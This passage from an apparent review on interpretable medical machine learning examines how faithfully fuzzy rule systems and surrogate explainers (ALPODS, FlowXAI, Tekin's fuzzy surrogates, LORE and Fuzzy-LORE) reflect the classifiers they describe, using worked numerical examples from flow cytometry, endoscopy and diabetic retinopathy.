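Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to building an opaque classifier and then fitting a simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model always matched the classifier, people could use it instead, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and Rudin concludes that users can't trust it.

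A user could catch these errors by running both models on the same case and comparing their answers. A difference in reasons is harder to notice when the answers match. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the same scores without using race.

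An interpretable model avoids both problems because, in Rudin's words, it provides explanations "which are faithful to what the model actually computes". It also lets users consider facts the model lacks. Suppose three populations vote for blood and two for marrow, and one of the votes for blood is "few progenitor B cells". A haematologist who knows that the patient's treatment has destroyed these cells can disregard that vote, which leaves a tie. The haematologist can do this only if they can see how the votes were combined.

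Rudin has also proposed a strict policy, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates. Under this policy, nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. FlowXAI came within about a point of the neural network on the Munich data, so a hospital would find it hard to justify using the network. This argument depends on whether FlowXAI is interpretable to the people who use it.

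Rudin adds that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. For a picture of a dog, one image classifier produced maps meant to show which parts of the picture it used for each class. The map for "Siberian husky" was nearly the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither explained why the classifier chose one over the other. Intrinsic rules can have this fault too, if their wording omits what separated the chosen class from the rejected one.

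### From an ALPODS decision to its sentence

Ultsch and colleagues write that human experts could understand and validate every diagnosis their system made. They cite Rudin to support their view that understandable systems need not be less accurate. However, information can be lost at several steps between an ALPODS decision and the sentence about blood.

**Merging conditions.** Dropping a condition because a stricter one covers it changes nothing with yes-or-no limits, but it can change the result with fuzzy ones. Suppose an event satisfies the looser condition to degree 0.9 and the stricter one to degree 0.6. If the degrees are combined by taking the minimum, the result is 0.6 with or without the looser condition. If they are multiplied, the result rises from 0.54 to 0.60 when the program drops it. Replacing an interval with a sign loses more information. A reader would count an event with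 a side scatter of 5.5 as "SS+", even if the program's interval ended at 5.0.

**Discarding populations** is harmless if the discarded populations have no part in the diagnosis. The main text of the ALPODS paper suggests they have none, because it builds the diagnostic system from the "relevant" populations. But the caption of the workflow diagram could also mean that all the populations contribute to the classification and the program explains only the most relevant ones. In that case, if there were 30 populations and the program explained five, those five could all favour blood while the other 25 favoured marrow by 16 to 9. The classification would be marrow, by 16 votes to 14, even though every displayed reason supported blood.

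The antibody list in the preprint by Ultsch and colleagues includes neither CD42, which marks thrombocytes, nor CD19, the usual marker for B cells. The experts therefore inferred the names "thrombocyte aggregates" and "progenitor B cells" from other measurements. Another laboratory that counted progenitor B cells with CD19 could get a different percentage for the same patient, and might not describe them as "few".

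**Replacing percentages with quantity words.** "Many" and "few" are relative to what is usual for each population. In the average Marburg blood sample, thrombocyte aggregates are "many" at 4.2% of events, while myeloid progenitor cells are "few" at 5.0%, even though there are more of them. A haematologist who knows both populations may expect this, but other readers can't tell from the sentence alone.

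The sentence also doesn't show whether the program combined the populations by "fuzzy conjunction" or by majority vote, both of which the 2024 paper describes. If it used the conjunction, the "and" in the sentence is part of the calculation, and a poor fit in either population weakens the conclusion. In a majority vote, "and" only joins two items on a list, and the importance of each population's vote depends on the margin. Either vote could change without affecting the diagnosis if the result was 5 to 0, but a 3 to 2 result needs all three winning votes.

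The sentence about blood names only two populations, but ALPODS found five in the Marburg data. Two votes out of five are not a majority, so if all five were used, there must have been at least one more vote for blood, which the sentence omits. The program used fewer populations in some test rounds. With three, two votes would be enough, and the sentence could be complete.

The leukaemia test raises another doubt about the vote. The second population corrected the one sample that the first had misclassified, but two equal votes for different answers make a tie. Something else must have settled that case, such as a rule for ties or the strength of each vote, though it's unclear from the sentence which.

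If the wording omits a necessary vote, it becomes the kind of second model that Rudin warned about, one that usually but not always agrees with the classifier.

### The decision tree in FlowXAI

FlowXAI's final decision tree makes the last step explicit, but it uses only the modules on the path that a case takes. Suppose five of the six modules for "normal or lymphoma?" favour "normal", and the sixth, which covers rare populations in the second tube, favours "lymphoma". The tree may have learned to check the sixth module first and diagnose lymphoma whenever that module favours it. A screen listing the cell populations from all six modules would then show mostly reasons for "normal" beside a diagnosis of lymphoma, even though the tree didn't use those reasons.

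The display should therefore include the path through the tree, which is probably short enough to print in a line or two. Thrun and colleagues have published rule files for the Marburg data with explicit limits on the markers, along with the population frequencies for each patient. They say the files represent the modules for the two tubes, so anyone repeating a diagnosis would also need the tree that combines them.

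### When rules for both classes apply

Even a reader with all the rules in words may be unable to tell which one wins. Consider a new sample, with the ramps, the two rules and the minimum from the first worked example:

| | Percentage of events | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Many thrombocyte aggregates | 2.72% | 0.60 |
| Few progenitor B cells | 0.81% | 0.70 |
| **Blood rule** | | **0.60** |
| Many myeloid progenitor cells | 25.9% | 0.55 |
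| Many early progenitor cells | 6.6% | 0.80 |
| **Marrow rule** | | **0.55** |

If a word applies at a degree of 0.5 or more, both rules are true of this sample. It has many thrombocyte aggregates and few progenitor B cells, as the blood rule requires, and many myeloid and early progenitor cells, as the marrow rule requires. The program picks blood because blood's 0.60 is higher than marrow's 0.55.

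If the share of thrombocyte aggregates falls from 2.72% to 2.50%, the blood rule drops to 0.54 and the diagnosis changes to marrow. All four descriptions are still true, so the two samples get the same wording but different diagnoses. Chance alone could cause such a reversal. If the program counted 10,000 events from a sample in which 2.72% were aggregates, the measured share would fall below about 2.53%, where the diagnosis changes, roughly one time in eight.

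Some systems also use numbers that the IF–THEN wording doesn't contain. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, who used fuzzy rules to predict which cluster a text belonged to, multiply each rule's firing strength by a "dominance score". The score is high for rules that fired strongly on training cases of their own class, both in absolute terms and compared with other rules. In one of their rule bases for comments by stroke patients, a rule for cluster 2 has a score of 0.42 and a rule for cluster 3 has 0.06. If a comment fits the cluster 3 rule perfectly and the cluster 2 rule to a degree of only 0.15, the totals are 0.06 and 0.063, so the system chooses cluster 2. The published tables list the scores, but someone who read only the rules would expect cluster 3.

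### What an exact statement requires

*Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* shows how to rewrite fuzzy rules so that exactly one of them applies to each case, apart from ties. The method covers classifiers in which the strongest rule decides:

1. For each fuzzy rule, find the region of measurements in which it fires at all.
2. For each combination of rules, find the region in which those rules fire and no others do.
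3. If only one rule fires in a region, give the whole region that rule's class.
4. If several fire, write one exact rule for each of them, with the added condition that it fires at least as strongly as its rivals for other classes.

The blood and marrow rules become four exact rules: one for samples where only the blood rule fires, one for samples where only the marrow rule fires, and two for samples where both fire. In general, N fuzzy rules can produce up to N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ exact ones, which is 80 for five rules and 5,120 for ten. The paper's experiments on standard datasets mostly stayed well below this maximum, but the results vary enormously:

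| Dataset | Fuzzy rules | Exact rules | Exact rules if every region must be a box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 4 | 15 | 96% |
| Australian credit applications | 3 | 4 | 48 | 86% |
| Appendicitis | 6 | 69 | 501 | 89% |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 8 | 686 | 104,102 | 44% |

Eight fuzzy rules divide up the vehicle data in a way that is too complicated for anyone to follow, although the rules look easy to understand. They are also inaccurate. By comparison, RIPPER, an ordinary rule learner, classified 68% of the vehicles correctly with 16 rules. However, the results for iris flowers and credit applications show that a fuzzy rule base can be about as simple as it looks.

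Even the exact rules depend on the membership functions, because they compare degrees of membership. In its small example, the paper translates one such comparison as a variable being "more Low" than another is "High". This translation is hard to get right, and at one point the text assigns a region to class 1 that the exact rule assigns to class 2.

The number of exact rules is also an imperfect measure of how hard a decision is to understand. With Gaussian curves, every fuzzy rule fires for every input, so there is only one region, and ten fuzzy rules produce only ten exact ones. That count is low, but a reader still has to compare all ten rules to understand a single decision.

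Explaining one patient's result requires much less information than describing the whole boundary. The rules classified the sample above as blood because "many myeloid progenitor cells" held to degree 0.55, lower than either condition for blood. This is the complete reason if each rule takes the minimum of its conditions' degrees and there are only these two rules. A display could add that, with the other percentages unchanged, the diagnosis would become marrow if thrombocyte aggregates fell below 2.53%. A haematologist could use that statement without knowing about degrees.

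### Is "Abnormal: High" an explanation?

The gastrointestinal classifier in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* comes closer to a direct link between rule and decision. Once it has labelled a patch's similarity to each prototype, it calculates the evidence for each class:

> evidence = average over the class's prototypes of (similarity × degree of the best-fitting label)

The classifier assigns each patch to the class with more evidence. To build rules from the same evidence, the program records which labels supported or opposed each class in the training patches, keeps the top conditions and removes duplicates. For one set of capsule endoscopy images, this produced 35 rules, none with more than six conditions. According to the paper, scoring these rules reproduces the classifier's decisions exactly.

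This is a good result, but what it proves depends on how the program scored the rules. If it used the evidence values behind the labels, the agreement follows from the construction. The labels alone would not always be enough, as a simplified example shows. Let each class have one prototype, and let "Low", "Med" and "High" be triangles with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1 that cross halfway between the peaks:

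| | Similarity to the abnormal prototype | Evidence for "abnormal" | Similarity to the normal prototype | Evidence for "normal" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.95 (High, to degree 0.90) | 0.86 | 0.50 (Med, to degree 1) | 0.50 | Abnormal |
| Patch B | 0.76 (High, to degree 0.52) | 0.40 | 0.50 (Med, to degree 1) | 0.50 | Normal |

Both patches are described as "Abnormal: High, Normal: Med", but they get opposite results. Patch B is classified as normal even though it resembles the abnormal prototype more. This happens because multiplying by the degree penalizes any similarity that falls between two labels. The real system uses at least five prototypes per class, so averaging should make such reversals rarer, but it doesn't rule them out.

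The similarity comes from a neural network that the rules don't explain. The network calculates each patch's features in the context of the whole image, so a reflection or a fold elsewhere can affect the similarity, even though the physician sees only the patch and the prototype.

A rule for a patch also doesn't explain the diagnosis of the image. The program calls an image abnormal when it classifies at least 98 of the image's 196 patches as abnormal. A polyp that fills a fifth of the picture covers about 39 patches, so to call that image abnormal, the program must also classify at least 59 patches without any polyp as abnormal. This can happen because the training labels mark every patch of an abnormal image as abnormal. The real polyp images averaged 124 patches classified as abnormal, and some of these may well have shown healthy tissue.

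The words "Abnormal: High" alone give an almost circular reason, that the tissue is abnormal because it closely resembles abnormal tissue. A gastroenterologist would normally mention a visible sign instead, such as redness, a raised edge or a missing vessel pattern. "Progenitor B cells" is a better term because a haematologist knows independently that these cells belong in the marrow and can judge whether the reason makes sense. The picture of the prototype supplies some of what the words lack. Gastroenterologists could also name the prototypes, as the experts did with the ALPODS populations, and mark any that show only bubbles or healthy tissue. The paper leaves evaluation with clinicians to future work.

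The rules reduced accuracy somewhat on the capsule images, where the fuzzy classifier had an area under the curve of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for a conventional classifier that used the same image features from a network trained on endoscopy pictures. On a second collection of endoscopy images, both classifiers reached 0.99.

### Tests for intrinsic rules

The most direct test is to classify the cases again using only what the physician receives. A programmer who has never seen the original code could implement the printed rules and compare the results with the program's. Since the rules are supposed to be the classifier, even one mismatch would show that the physician's version is missing something. The test needs many cases. If all 14 Marburg samples matched, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 19%, but if all 3,899 samples in one of FlowXAI's test sets matched, it would almost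 certainly be below 0.1%.

For ALPODS, nobody could run this test from the published tables alone, because the signs have no numerical limits and one condition refers to CD4, which the laboratories didn't measure. That condition is missing a digit and might refer to CD34 or CD45. Mature B cells also have low side scatter and a lot of HLA-DR, and they usually make up at least 1% of the white cells in blood. The rule selects only 0.3% of blood events, so its last condition must exclude most mature B cells. "CD34not(+)" would include them, because they carry no CD34, whereas "CD45not(+)" would exclude them. The Dresden rule for hematogones, which are also B-cell precursors, contains "CD45not(+)", so CD45 is the better guess. Anyone could check this by calculating the percentages both ways from the published data.

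Another test is to remove a population and see whether the diagnosis changes. Removing populations that the explanation doesn't mention is more informative than removing one it cites. If the diagnosis changes, the explanation has left out something that mattered. Removing a cited population may not change the diagnosis even if that population contributed to it, because a vote of 5 to 0 would have the same outcome without any one of the five.

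The tester should remove the population's vote but leave its cells in the sample. Myeloid progenitor cells make up 43% of events in an average marrow sample, and deleting them would multiply every other percentage by 1.75. Thrombocyte aggregates at 1.5% would rise to 2.6%, changing their label from "few" to "many", so the diagnosis could change for a reason that has nothing to do with myeloid cells.

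The tester can also change one measurement and leave the rest alone. None of the printed Marburg rules has a condition on forward scatter, CD7 or CD56. If the tester shuffled the CD56 values among all the events in a sample, every population should keep the same cells and the diagnosis should not change. Any change would prove that the printed rules are incomplete. For a marker that the rules do use, the tester could calculate where the diagnosis should change and then check that it changes there.

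The published studies report little of this:

| | Classifying again from the rules | Removing a population or prototype | Changing one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultsch and colleagues (ALPODS) | Not reported | Only a comparison of accuracy with one and two populations, for leukaemia | Not reported |
| Thrun and colleagues (FlowXAI) | Not reported, but rule files are available for Marburg | Not reported | Not reported |
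| *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* | Exact agreement | Not reported | Not reported |

Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that they did no dedicated experiments on fluorescence drift, new batches of antibodies or different instruments. These would mainly test whether the diagnosis stays correct when the measurements shift. The same altered files could also show whether the diagnosis changes where the rules predict, so a laboratory could test robustness and faithfulness together.

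## How closely can fuzzy rules imitate another model?

In the largest recent test, fuzzy rules fitted to another classifier's answers agreed with it on nearly 90% of new cases, about as often as an ordinary decision tree did. Fuzzy rules imitate a model much less closely on some tasks where it predicts a number, and when its answer depends on a combination of variables that are uninformative individually. Even rules that agree with the model on 90% of cases overall can be close to guessing on difficult patients.

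### Building a fuzzy surrogate

Nobody needs to look inside a model to build a surrogate for it. The model's answers to a set of cases are enough, and they take the place of the true diagnoses. Tekin (2026), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, adapts Wang and Mendel's grid procedure for this purpose:

1. Run the training cases through the model and record its answers.
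2. For each variable, fit a small decision tree that predicts the answers from that variable alone. With three leaves, it has two splits, which mark where the answers tend to change.
3. Centre "low", "medium" and "high" on the middles of the three ranges between the splits.
4. Keep the four to seven variables that reveal the most about the answers when taken one at a time.
5. For every combination of labels, add up the degrees to which the training cases fit it, separately for each answer. The answer with the largest total becomes the THEN part, and its share of the sum is the rule's confidence.
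6. Discard rules with low confidence or very few cases, and shorten the others.
7. Let the rules vote on cases that played no part in the first six steps, and compare the results with the model's answers.

If the model misclassifies a marrow sample as blood, the sample counts towards "blood" in step 5, because a surrogate should reproduce the model's mistakes too.

The labels follow the model's boundaries only roughly. Suppose thrombocyte aggregates range from 0% to 8% of events and the model's output changes at 2% and 4%. The labels then peak at 1%, 3% and 6%. "Medium" and "high" cross halfway between their peaks, at 4.5%, so a sample with 4.2% is still "medium" to degree 0.6, although it lies above the model's boundary at 4%. A single sample with 20% would move the peak of "high" to 12% and the crossing point to 7.5%.

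The procedure also gives these labels to variables that aren't quantities. One of Tekin's rules for heart disease begins "IF cp IS High", where "cp" is a code for the type of chest pain. In the usual version of this dataset, the highest code stands for patients without symptoms. Tekin considers the rule immediately interpretable by an expert, but a cardiologist would probably read "high chest pain type" as severe pain rather than an absence of symptoms.

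### Tekin's benchmark

Tekin tested the method on 12 classification datasets, on subjects from credit to breast cancer, and on one regression dataset, where the model predicts a number describing the progress of diabetes. The models came from four families: random forests, XGBoost, neural networks and support vector machines (which separate classes with a single, possibly curved, boundary). Tekin split each dataset into three parts, learned the rules from two and tested them on the third, rotating the parts so that each was used once for testing.

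For regression, fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0.

| | Fuzzy rules | Crisp decision tree | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, 12 classification datasets | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.963, only on the cases it covers |
| Fidelity, diabetes regression | 0.741 | About 0.77 | Not applicable |
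| Fidelity, all 13 datasets | 0.878 | 0.890 | Not applicable |
| Share of cases covered | 99.96% | 100% | 22.8% |

Tekin formally tested whether the fuzzy rules and the trees differ by less than five percentage points and concluded that they are equivalent in practice. Still, the rules' fidelity of 0.889 means that in about one case in nine, they explain an answer the model didn't give.

The comparison slightly favours the trees, because Tekin tuned their depth but left the fuzzy rules at their default settings. After tuning, the rules reached 0.904 on five of the datasets, compared with 0.893 for the trees. Tekin says in one passage that both methods were tuned equally for this second comparison, but in another that the trees were untuned, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

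The program Anchors explains one case at a time. It adds conditions to a crisp rule until it estimates that the model gives the same answer for at least 95% of similar cases that satisfy the rule. The method therefore requires high agreement, which leaves most cases without a rule. It also produced valid rules for only 7 of the 12 classification datasets. Anchors scores 0.963 on the 22.8% of cases it covers, but the fuzzy rules could be better on those same cases. If they matched the model on all of them, they would need to match it on only 86% of the rest to reach their overall score of 0.889. Testing this would require comparing both methods on the same cases.

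Tekin also rebuilt four other fuzzy methods from their published descriptions. In one test, their fidelity ranged from 0.668 to 0.886, compared with 0.902 for Tekin's rules and 0.920 for trees. The original programs might have done better, and Tekin suspects that a fault in one rebuilt version caused an especially low result.

### Does it matter where the labels go?

On the five-dataset subset, with random forests as the models, Tekin changed only the placement of the labels:

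| Placement of the labels | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of cases per label | 0.868 |
| Equal widths | 0.869 |
| Centres found by k-means | 0.886 |
| The model's own boundaries | 0.893 |

Using the model's boundaries helps, but k-means scores only 0.7 points lower without any information about the model. This gap is no larger than the typical variation of about 0.8 points per dataset that Tekin found when repeating the experiments with different random splits. K-means was also clearly better on one of the five datasets, by 0.856 to 0.829. A designer who wants labels that reflect natural groups in the data, rather than the behavior of one model, would therefore lose little fidelity by using k-means.

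The t-norm mattered more than the placement. With the minimum instead of the product, average fidelity fell from 0.893 to 0.857.

### What 90% agreement can hide

Suppose a surrogate agrees with a model on 900 of 1,000 patients. If it matches the model on 784 (98%) of the 800 patients for whom the model's answer is clear, it matches on only 116 (58%) of the 200 borderline patients, which is little better than a coin toss. This pattern is likely because a small error in the position of a boundary changes the answers only for cases near it. Physicians are also most likely to want explanations for these borderline patients. Reporting fidelity separately for borderline cases, such as those to which the model gives a probability between 0.35 and 0.65, would reveal the problem.

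Unequal class sizes inflate fidelity just as they inflate accuracy. If a model classifies 90 of 100 patients as healthy, the single rule "everyone is healthy" has 90% fidelity. In *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks*, Aghaeipoor, Sabokrou and Fernández (2023) found that the fuzzy surrogates with the highest fidelity on a very unbalanced dataset of breast cancer subtypes had only about two rules. The researchers judged the high fidelity unreliable because the rules were poor at telling the classes apart. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), in its review of evaluation methods, lists the option of calculating fidelity separately for each class. The rule "everyone is healthy" would then score 100% for the healthy class and 0% for the other.

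The disagreements may also include the cases that justify using a complex model. In the earlier example of a classifier that was right on 90 of 100 samples, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could be only 85% accurate, and a simple linear model trained on the data might do better. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that high-fidelity surrogates for networks that predict numbers often failed to reproduce what made the networks better than simpler models. Several were less accurate than linear models trained directly on the data.

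### Exclusive-or patterns

In an exclusive-or pattern, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds. Take a model that calls a cell abnormal if exactly one of two markers is high:

| Cell | Marker A | Marker B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Normal |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | Abnormal |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Abnormal |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Normal |

Of the two cells with a low A, one is normal and one abnormal, and the same is true of the two cells with a high A. Splitting on marker A at 3 therefore leaves an even mix on both sides, and the Simpson index stays at 0.50. Splitting on marker B alone gives the same result. Tekin's one-variable trees therefore gain nothing from a boundary at 3 on either marker. In a table with many variables, step 4 might even discard both markers, since neither separates normal from abnormal cells by itself. ALPODS would have the same difficulty, because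 it also evaluates one condition at a time.

But fuzzy rules can express the pattern. If "low" and "high" meet at 3, four rules are enough, such as "IF A is low AND B is high, THEN abnormal". The difficulty is finding the boundaries between "low" and "high".

In Tekin's artificial exclusive-or data, a random forest classified 98.7% of cases correctly, but the fuzzy surrogate's fidelity to it was only 0.736. The 1992 version of Wang and Mendel's method did no better than 0.752. Crisp trees averaged 0.839 but fell to 0.540 in one round. Their results probably varied so much because a tree's first split uses only one variable, which makes it more or less arbitrary here. If that split happens to fall near the middle, the next ones can separate the classes.

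Slanted boundaries caused much less trouble. When a diagonal line or a boundary that mixed five variables separated the classes, the surrogate's fidelity stayed within about 3 to 6 points of the model's accuracy. In these cases, each variable still gives some information about the class.

Aghaeipoor and colleagues had more success with an exclusive-or task in which only two of ten variables mattered. One of their surrogates reached a fidelity of 93%, and its rule base for one version of the network had five rules. They fixed evenly spaced labels in advance, so they didn't need to find boundaries. To choose up to three variables for each training case, they used attribution scores from the trained network, which can identify variables that matter only in combination.

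However, as the paper describes the algorithm, the class in each rule comes from the true label of a training case, not from the network's output. The network only guides the choice of variables. The surrogate's accuracy of 96.5% was higher than its fidelity, which fits this description. The rules may have learned the task itself, and agree with the network mainly because the network learned it too.

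### Too many variables for the data

The Ionosphere dataset has 351 radar measurements and 34 variables. With three labels per variable, there would be about 17 quadrillion combinations. Tekin's program keeps four of the variables, which leaves 81 combinations. But only about 71 training cases lie in the region where the model's predictions are uncertain, fewer than one per combination, so the rules there depend on a handful of cases and on partial matches with cases from neighbouring combinations.

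Keeping so few variables also makes the explanation less complete, because the model may use any of the other 30 and the surrogate's rules can't include them. For datasets with more than 30 variables and fewer than 200 cases, Tekin recommends "extreme caution" or reducing the number of variables beforehand. Reducing them only helps a practitioner if the new variables still have meaningful names.

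### When the model predicts a number

On California Housing, a dataset of 20,640 cases for predicting house prices, the fuzzy rules had a fidelity of 0.422 and the crisp trees 0.840. Tekin mainly blames the rules' THEN parts. Each rule predicts one fixed value, and the rule base has only a few such values, so it can't match prices that vary continuously.

This can't be the full explanation, because each leaf of an ordinary regression tree also predicts one fixed value. A few fixed values can also give a close fit. If a model's outputs were spread evenly over a range, a surrogate that could only predict the midpoint of the lowest, middle or highest third would still reach an R² of 1 − 1/3² = 0.89, provided it always chose the right third.

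The coarse IF parts probably matter more. House prices depend heavily on location, and three labels for latitude and three for longitude distinguish only nine areas in all of California. A tree can keep dividing the region around San Francisco until each part has similar prices. The fuzzy program also did not benefit from the model's boundaries here, because Tekin uses them only for classification.

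The gap was three points on the diabetes data, so fuzzy surrogates don't fail on every regression task. Tekin recommends trees for regression for now, but plans to try Takagi–Sugeno rules, whose THEN part is a formula. A formula would let the output vary within each area, but it would also make part of the explanation numerical again.

### Explaining one case at a time

Enlarging a global surrogate, which imitates the model for all cases, can usually increase its fidelity. *ReasonX* (2026) gives an example in which a tree with three levels agreed with an XGBoost model on 92.1% of unseen cases. Deeper trees would agree more often but give longer rules. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) argue that global rules are often either inaccurate or too complex, and that it is better to start with single cases. They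 reason that the model's boundary may be complicated overall but is probably simple near any one case, because a model with a complicated boundary everywhere would be overfitted: it would have memorized its training data instead of learning a general pattern.

Several of the same researchers developed LORE, which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) describe in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. It uses crisp rules and works as follows:

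1. Make many copies of the case and change their values at random over ten rounds. After each change, favour copies that are still similar to the original.
2. Do this twice, once favouring copies that get the same answer from the model and once favouring copies that get a different one.
3. Fit a decision tree to all these artificial neighbours and the model's answers to them.
4. Read the explanation off the path that the original case takes through the tree.
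5. Look for paths to a different answer, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the case fails.

The last step produces counterfactual rules, which describe changes to the input that would change the answer. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule for this refusal is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". The tree would predict approval if the income were above 900 or if the applicant had a different job.

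In tests on credit and criminal justice data, LORE's trees made the same prediction as the model for 93% and 94% of the cases they explained, compared with 88% and 90% for a single global tree. Guidotti and colleagues also report a fidelity of 0.99, but they measured it on the neighbours used to train the tree, so it is weak evidence of fidelity on new cases. The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When the researchers ran cases with the suggested changes through the model, its prediction matched the tree's only 59% of the time, so an applicant who made a suggested change might well be refused again.

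### Fuzzy versions for diabetic retinopathy

*Fuzzy-LORE* (Maaroof, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) replaced the crisp tree with a fuzzy one to explain RETIPROGRAM. A hospital in Reus, Spain, uses this program to estimate a diabetic patient's risk of retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. RETIPROGRAM is a fuzzy random forest, so its trees already use labels, but it has too many trees for anyone to read. The local tree uses the same labels as the forest. *Fuzzy-LORE* generates neighbours with a method from the group's earlier work, *Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes*, which uses the definitions of the labels to decide which changes to try.

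One of their examples is a 61-year-old patient with an HbA1c of 9. HbA1c reflects the average blood sugar over the past few months. The value fits "8 to 9" to degree 0.2 and "more than 9" to degree 0.8, and the explanation is:

> IF HbA1c is more than 9, THEN high risk (confidence 0.757)

Another rule in the tree leads to "low risk" if HbA1c is "6 to 7" and urine protein is normal. The patient already meets the second condition. The program sets HbA1c to 6.5, the centre of "6 to 7", which raises this rule's confidence from 0 to 0.78. Because this is more than 0.757, the program presents lowering HbA1c from 9 to 6.5 as a counterfactual.

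A physician can discuss this target with the patient, but it isn't necessarily the smallest sufficient change. The program compares the new rule with the old rule's original confidence, even though the old rule would no longer fire at 6.5. The answer could therefore change at an HbA1c above 6.5, and a patient might think they had to lower it further than the model requires.

Maaroof and colleagues compared the methods on 1,111 patients who weren't in the forest's training data:

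| How often the tree and the forest agree | On the patient | On the artificial neighbours | On the counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 95% | 96% | 79% |
| *Contextualized LORE for Fuzzy Attributes* | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Fuzzy-LORE | 100% | 99% | 96% |

The better counterfactuals are valuable because a patient might act on them. But the forest was unusually easy for the fuzzy tree to imitate because it uses the same labels, and the results might be worse for a neural network. The forest was also 80% accurate, so even a perfect imitation would explain a wrong prediction for about one patient in five.

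*Multi-Class Fuzzy-LORE* (2023) extends the method to four levels of retinopathy, from none to severe. Its main example is a 65-year-old with an HbA1c of 10.5 who takes tablets for diabetes and was diagnosed ten years ago. The rule for the model's answer, class 1, has three conditions. "10 to 15 years since diagnosis" holds to degree 0.5, and "HbA1c more than 9" and "tablets" hold fully. The t-norm is the minimum, so the three together hold to degree 0.5, and multiplying by the rule weight of 0.73 gives a confidence of about 0.36.

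One counterfactual changes only the treatment, from tablets to diet alone, and the tree then gives class 0, the lowest level. As advice, this would be dangerous for someone with such a high HbA1c. Patients who manage with diet alone usually have milder diabetes, so the forest has probably learned to associate the lack of medication with lower levels, even though stopping the tablets wouldn't make the disease milder.

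*Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems* distinguishes two uses of counterfactuals. They can show users what to change to get a different result, and they can help experts notice that a classifier's strategy isn't reasonable. The diet example is useless to someone who wants a different result, but a diabetes specialist would see at once from it that the model shouldn't guide treatment decisions.

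Nearly all the counterfactuals in the 2023 study changed the model's answer, and they stayed close to the original patient. They were also very similar to each other, with a diversity score below 20%, so a patient who couldn't make one of the suggested changes would often find the others no more practical.

### Disagreement among the rules as a warning

Several fuzzy rules can fire for the same case and support different answers. Tekin measures this disagreement with the entropy of the classes' shares of the total firing strength:

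> H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of one class. If blood rules fire at 0.60 and marrow rules at 0.55, the shares are 0.52 and 0.48, and H is almost 1, the maximum for two classes. If the marrow rules fire at only 0.05, H falls to 0.39. H is 0 when all the rules that fire agree.

The rules tended to disagree with the model more where the model was less certain. The rank correlation between disagreement and uncertainty averaged 0.42 and was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 classification datasets. The exception was Ionosphere, where the correlation was almost exactly zero, which is consistent with the shortage of borderline cases in that dataset.

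However, disagreement among the rules is a weak warning that the model is wrong. Its area under the curve was 0.586, not far above guessing. The model's own probabilities reached 0.766, so they are the better warning when they are available. Disagreement could still help when a supplier's program outputs only its final answer. It can also show which rules conflict, and a haematologist may learn more from "many thrombocyte aggregates, but also many myeloid progenitor cells" than from "probability 0.55".

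Tekin also reports, more encouragingly, that flagging every case whose rules disagreed more than in the median case caught 73% of the model's errors on average. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.586. The published shares of errors caught and of flags that were correct imply an average area under the curve of about 0.73 for the flags alone. The full score should do at least as well, because turning a graded score into a yes-or-no flag normally loses information. Until somebody explains the difference, it would be unwise to rely on the flags in a clinic.

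Crisp trees can give a similar warning, although Tekin presents it as unique to fuzzy rules. Each case follows a single path through a tree, but the leaf it reaches often contains training cases with different answers. A 60/40 mix in that leaf signals doubt much as two rival rules do.

### Agreement for different reasons

An explanation with high fidelity can still name the wrong variable, as in the earlier example with progenitor cells. Suppose a model uses only HbA1c and predicts a high risk of retinopathy whenever it is above 9. Suppose also that half the patients are above 9, and that 95% of these take insulin, compared with 5% of the others. The rule "IF treatment is insulin, THEN high risk" would then agree with the model on 95% of unseen patients, well above the average in Tekin's benchmark.

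Artificial neighbours can expose this error. LORE changes values at random, so it produces patients with a high HbA1c and no insulin, and patients with a low HbA1c who take it. If the two varied independently, the insulin rule would agree with the model only half the time. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures fidelity on altered copies of a case, and presents a high value as a sign that the explanation represents the model's local behaviour well. That conclusion is safer when fidelity is measured on altered copies than on real patients. However, some of the copies may describe people who could not exist, and a surrogate may use some of its few rules to fit them.

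Some researchers require more than a high fidelity score. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts measured fidelity with methods that force the surrogate to match the model on every input in a chosen domain. A surrogate that relied on insulin would fail if that domain included every combination of values. The false rule would still pass if the domain included only realistic patients and the ones taking insulin were exactly those with a high HbA1c.

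Fuzzy rules can imitate some models exactly. *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks* (Mantas, Puche and Mantas, 2006) converts a trained neural network into an equivalent system of fuzzy rules. However, the rules' conditions are about similarity, and a physician would find "similar to this pattern" harder to check than "HbA1c is high".

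## Can practitioners understand and use the rules?

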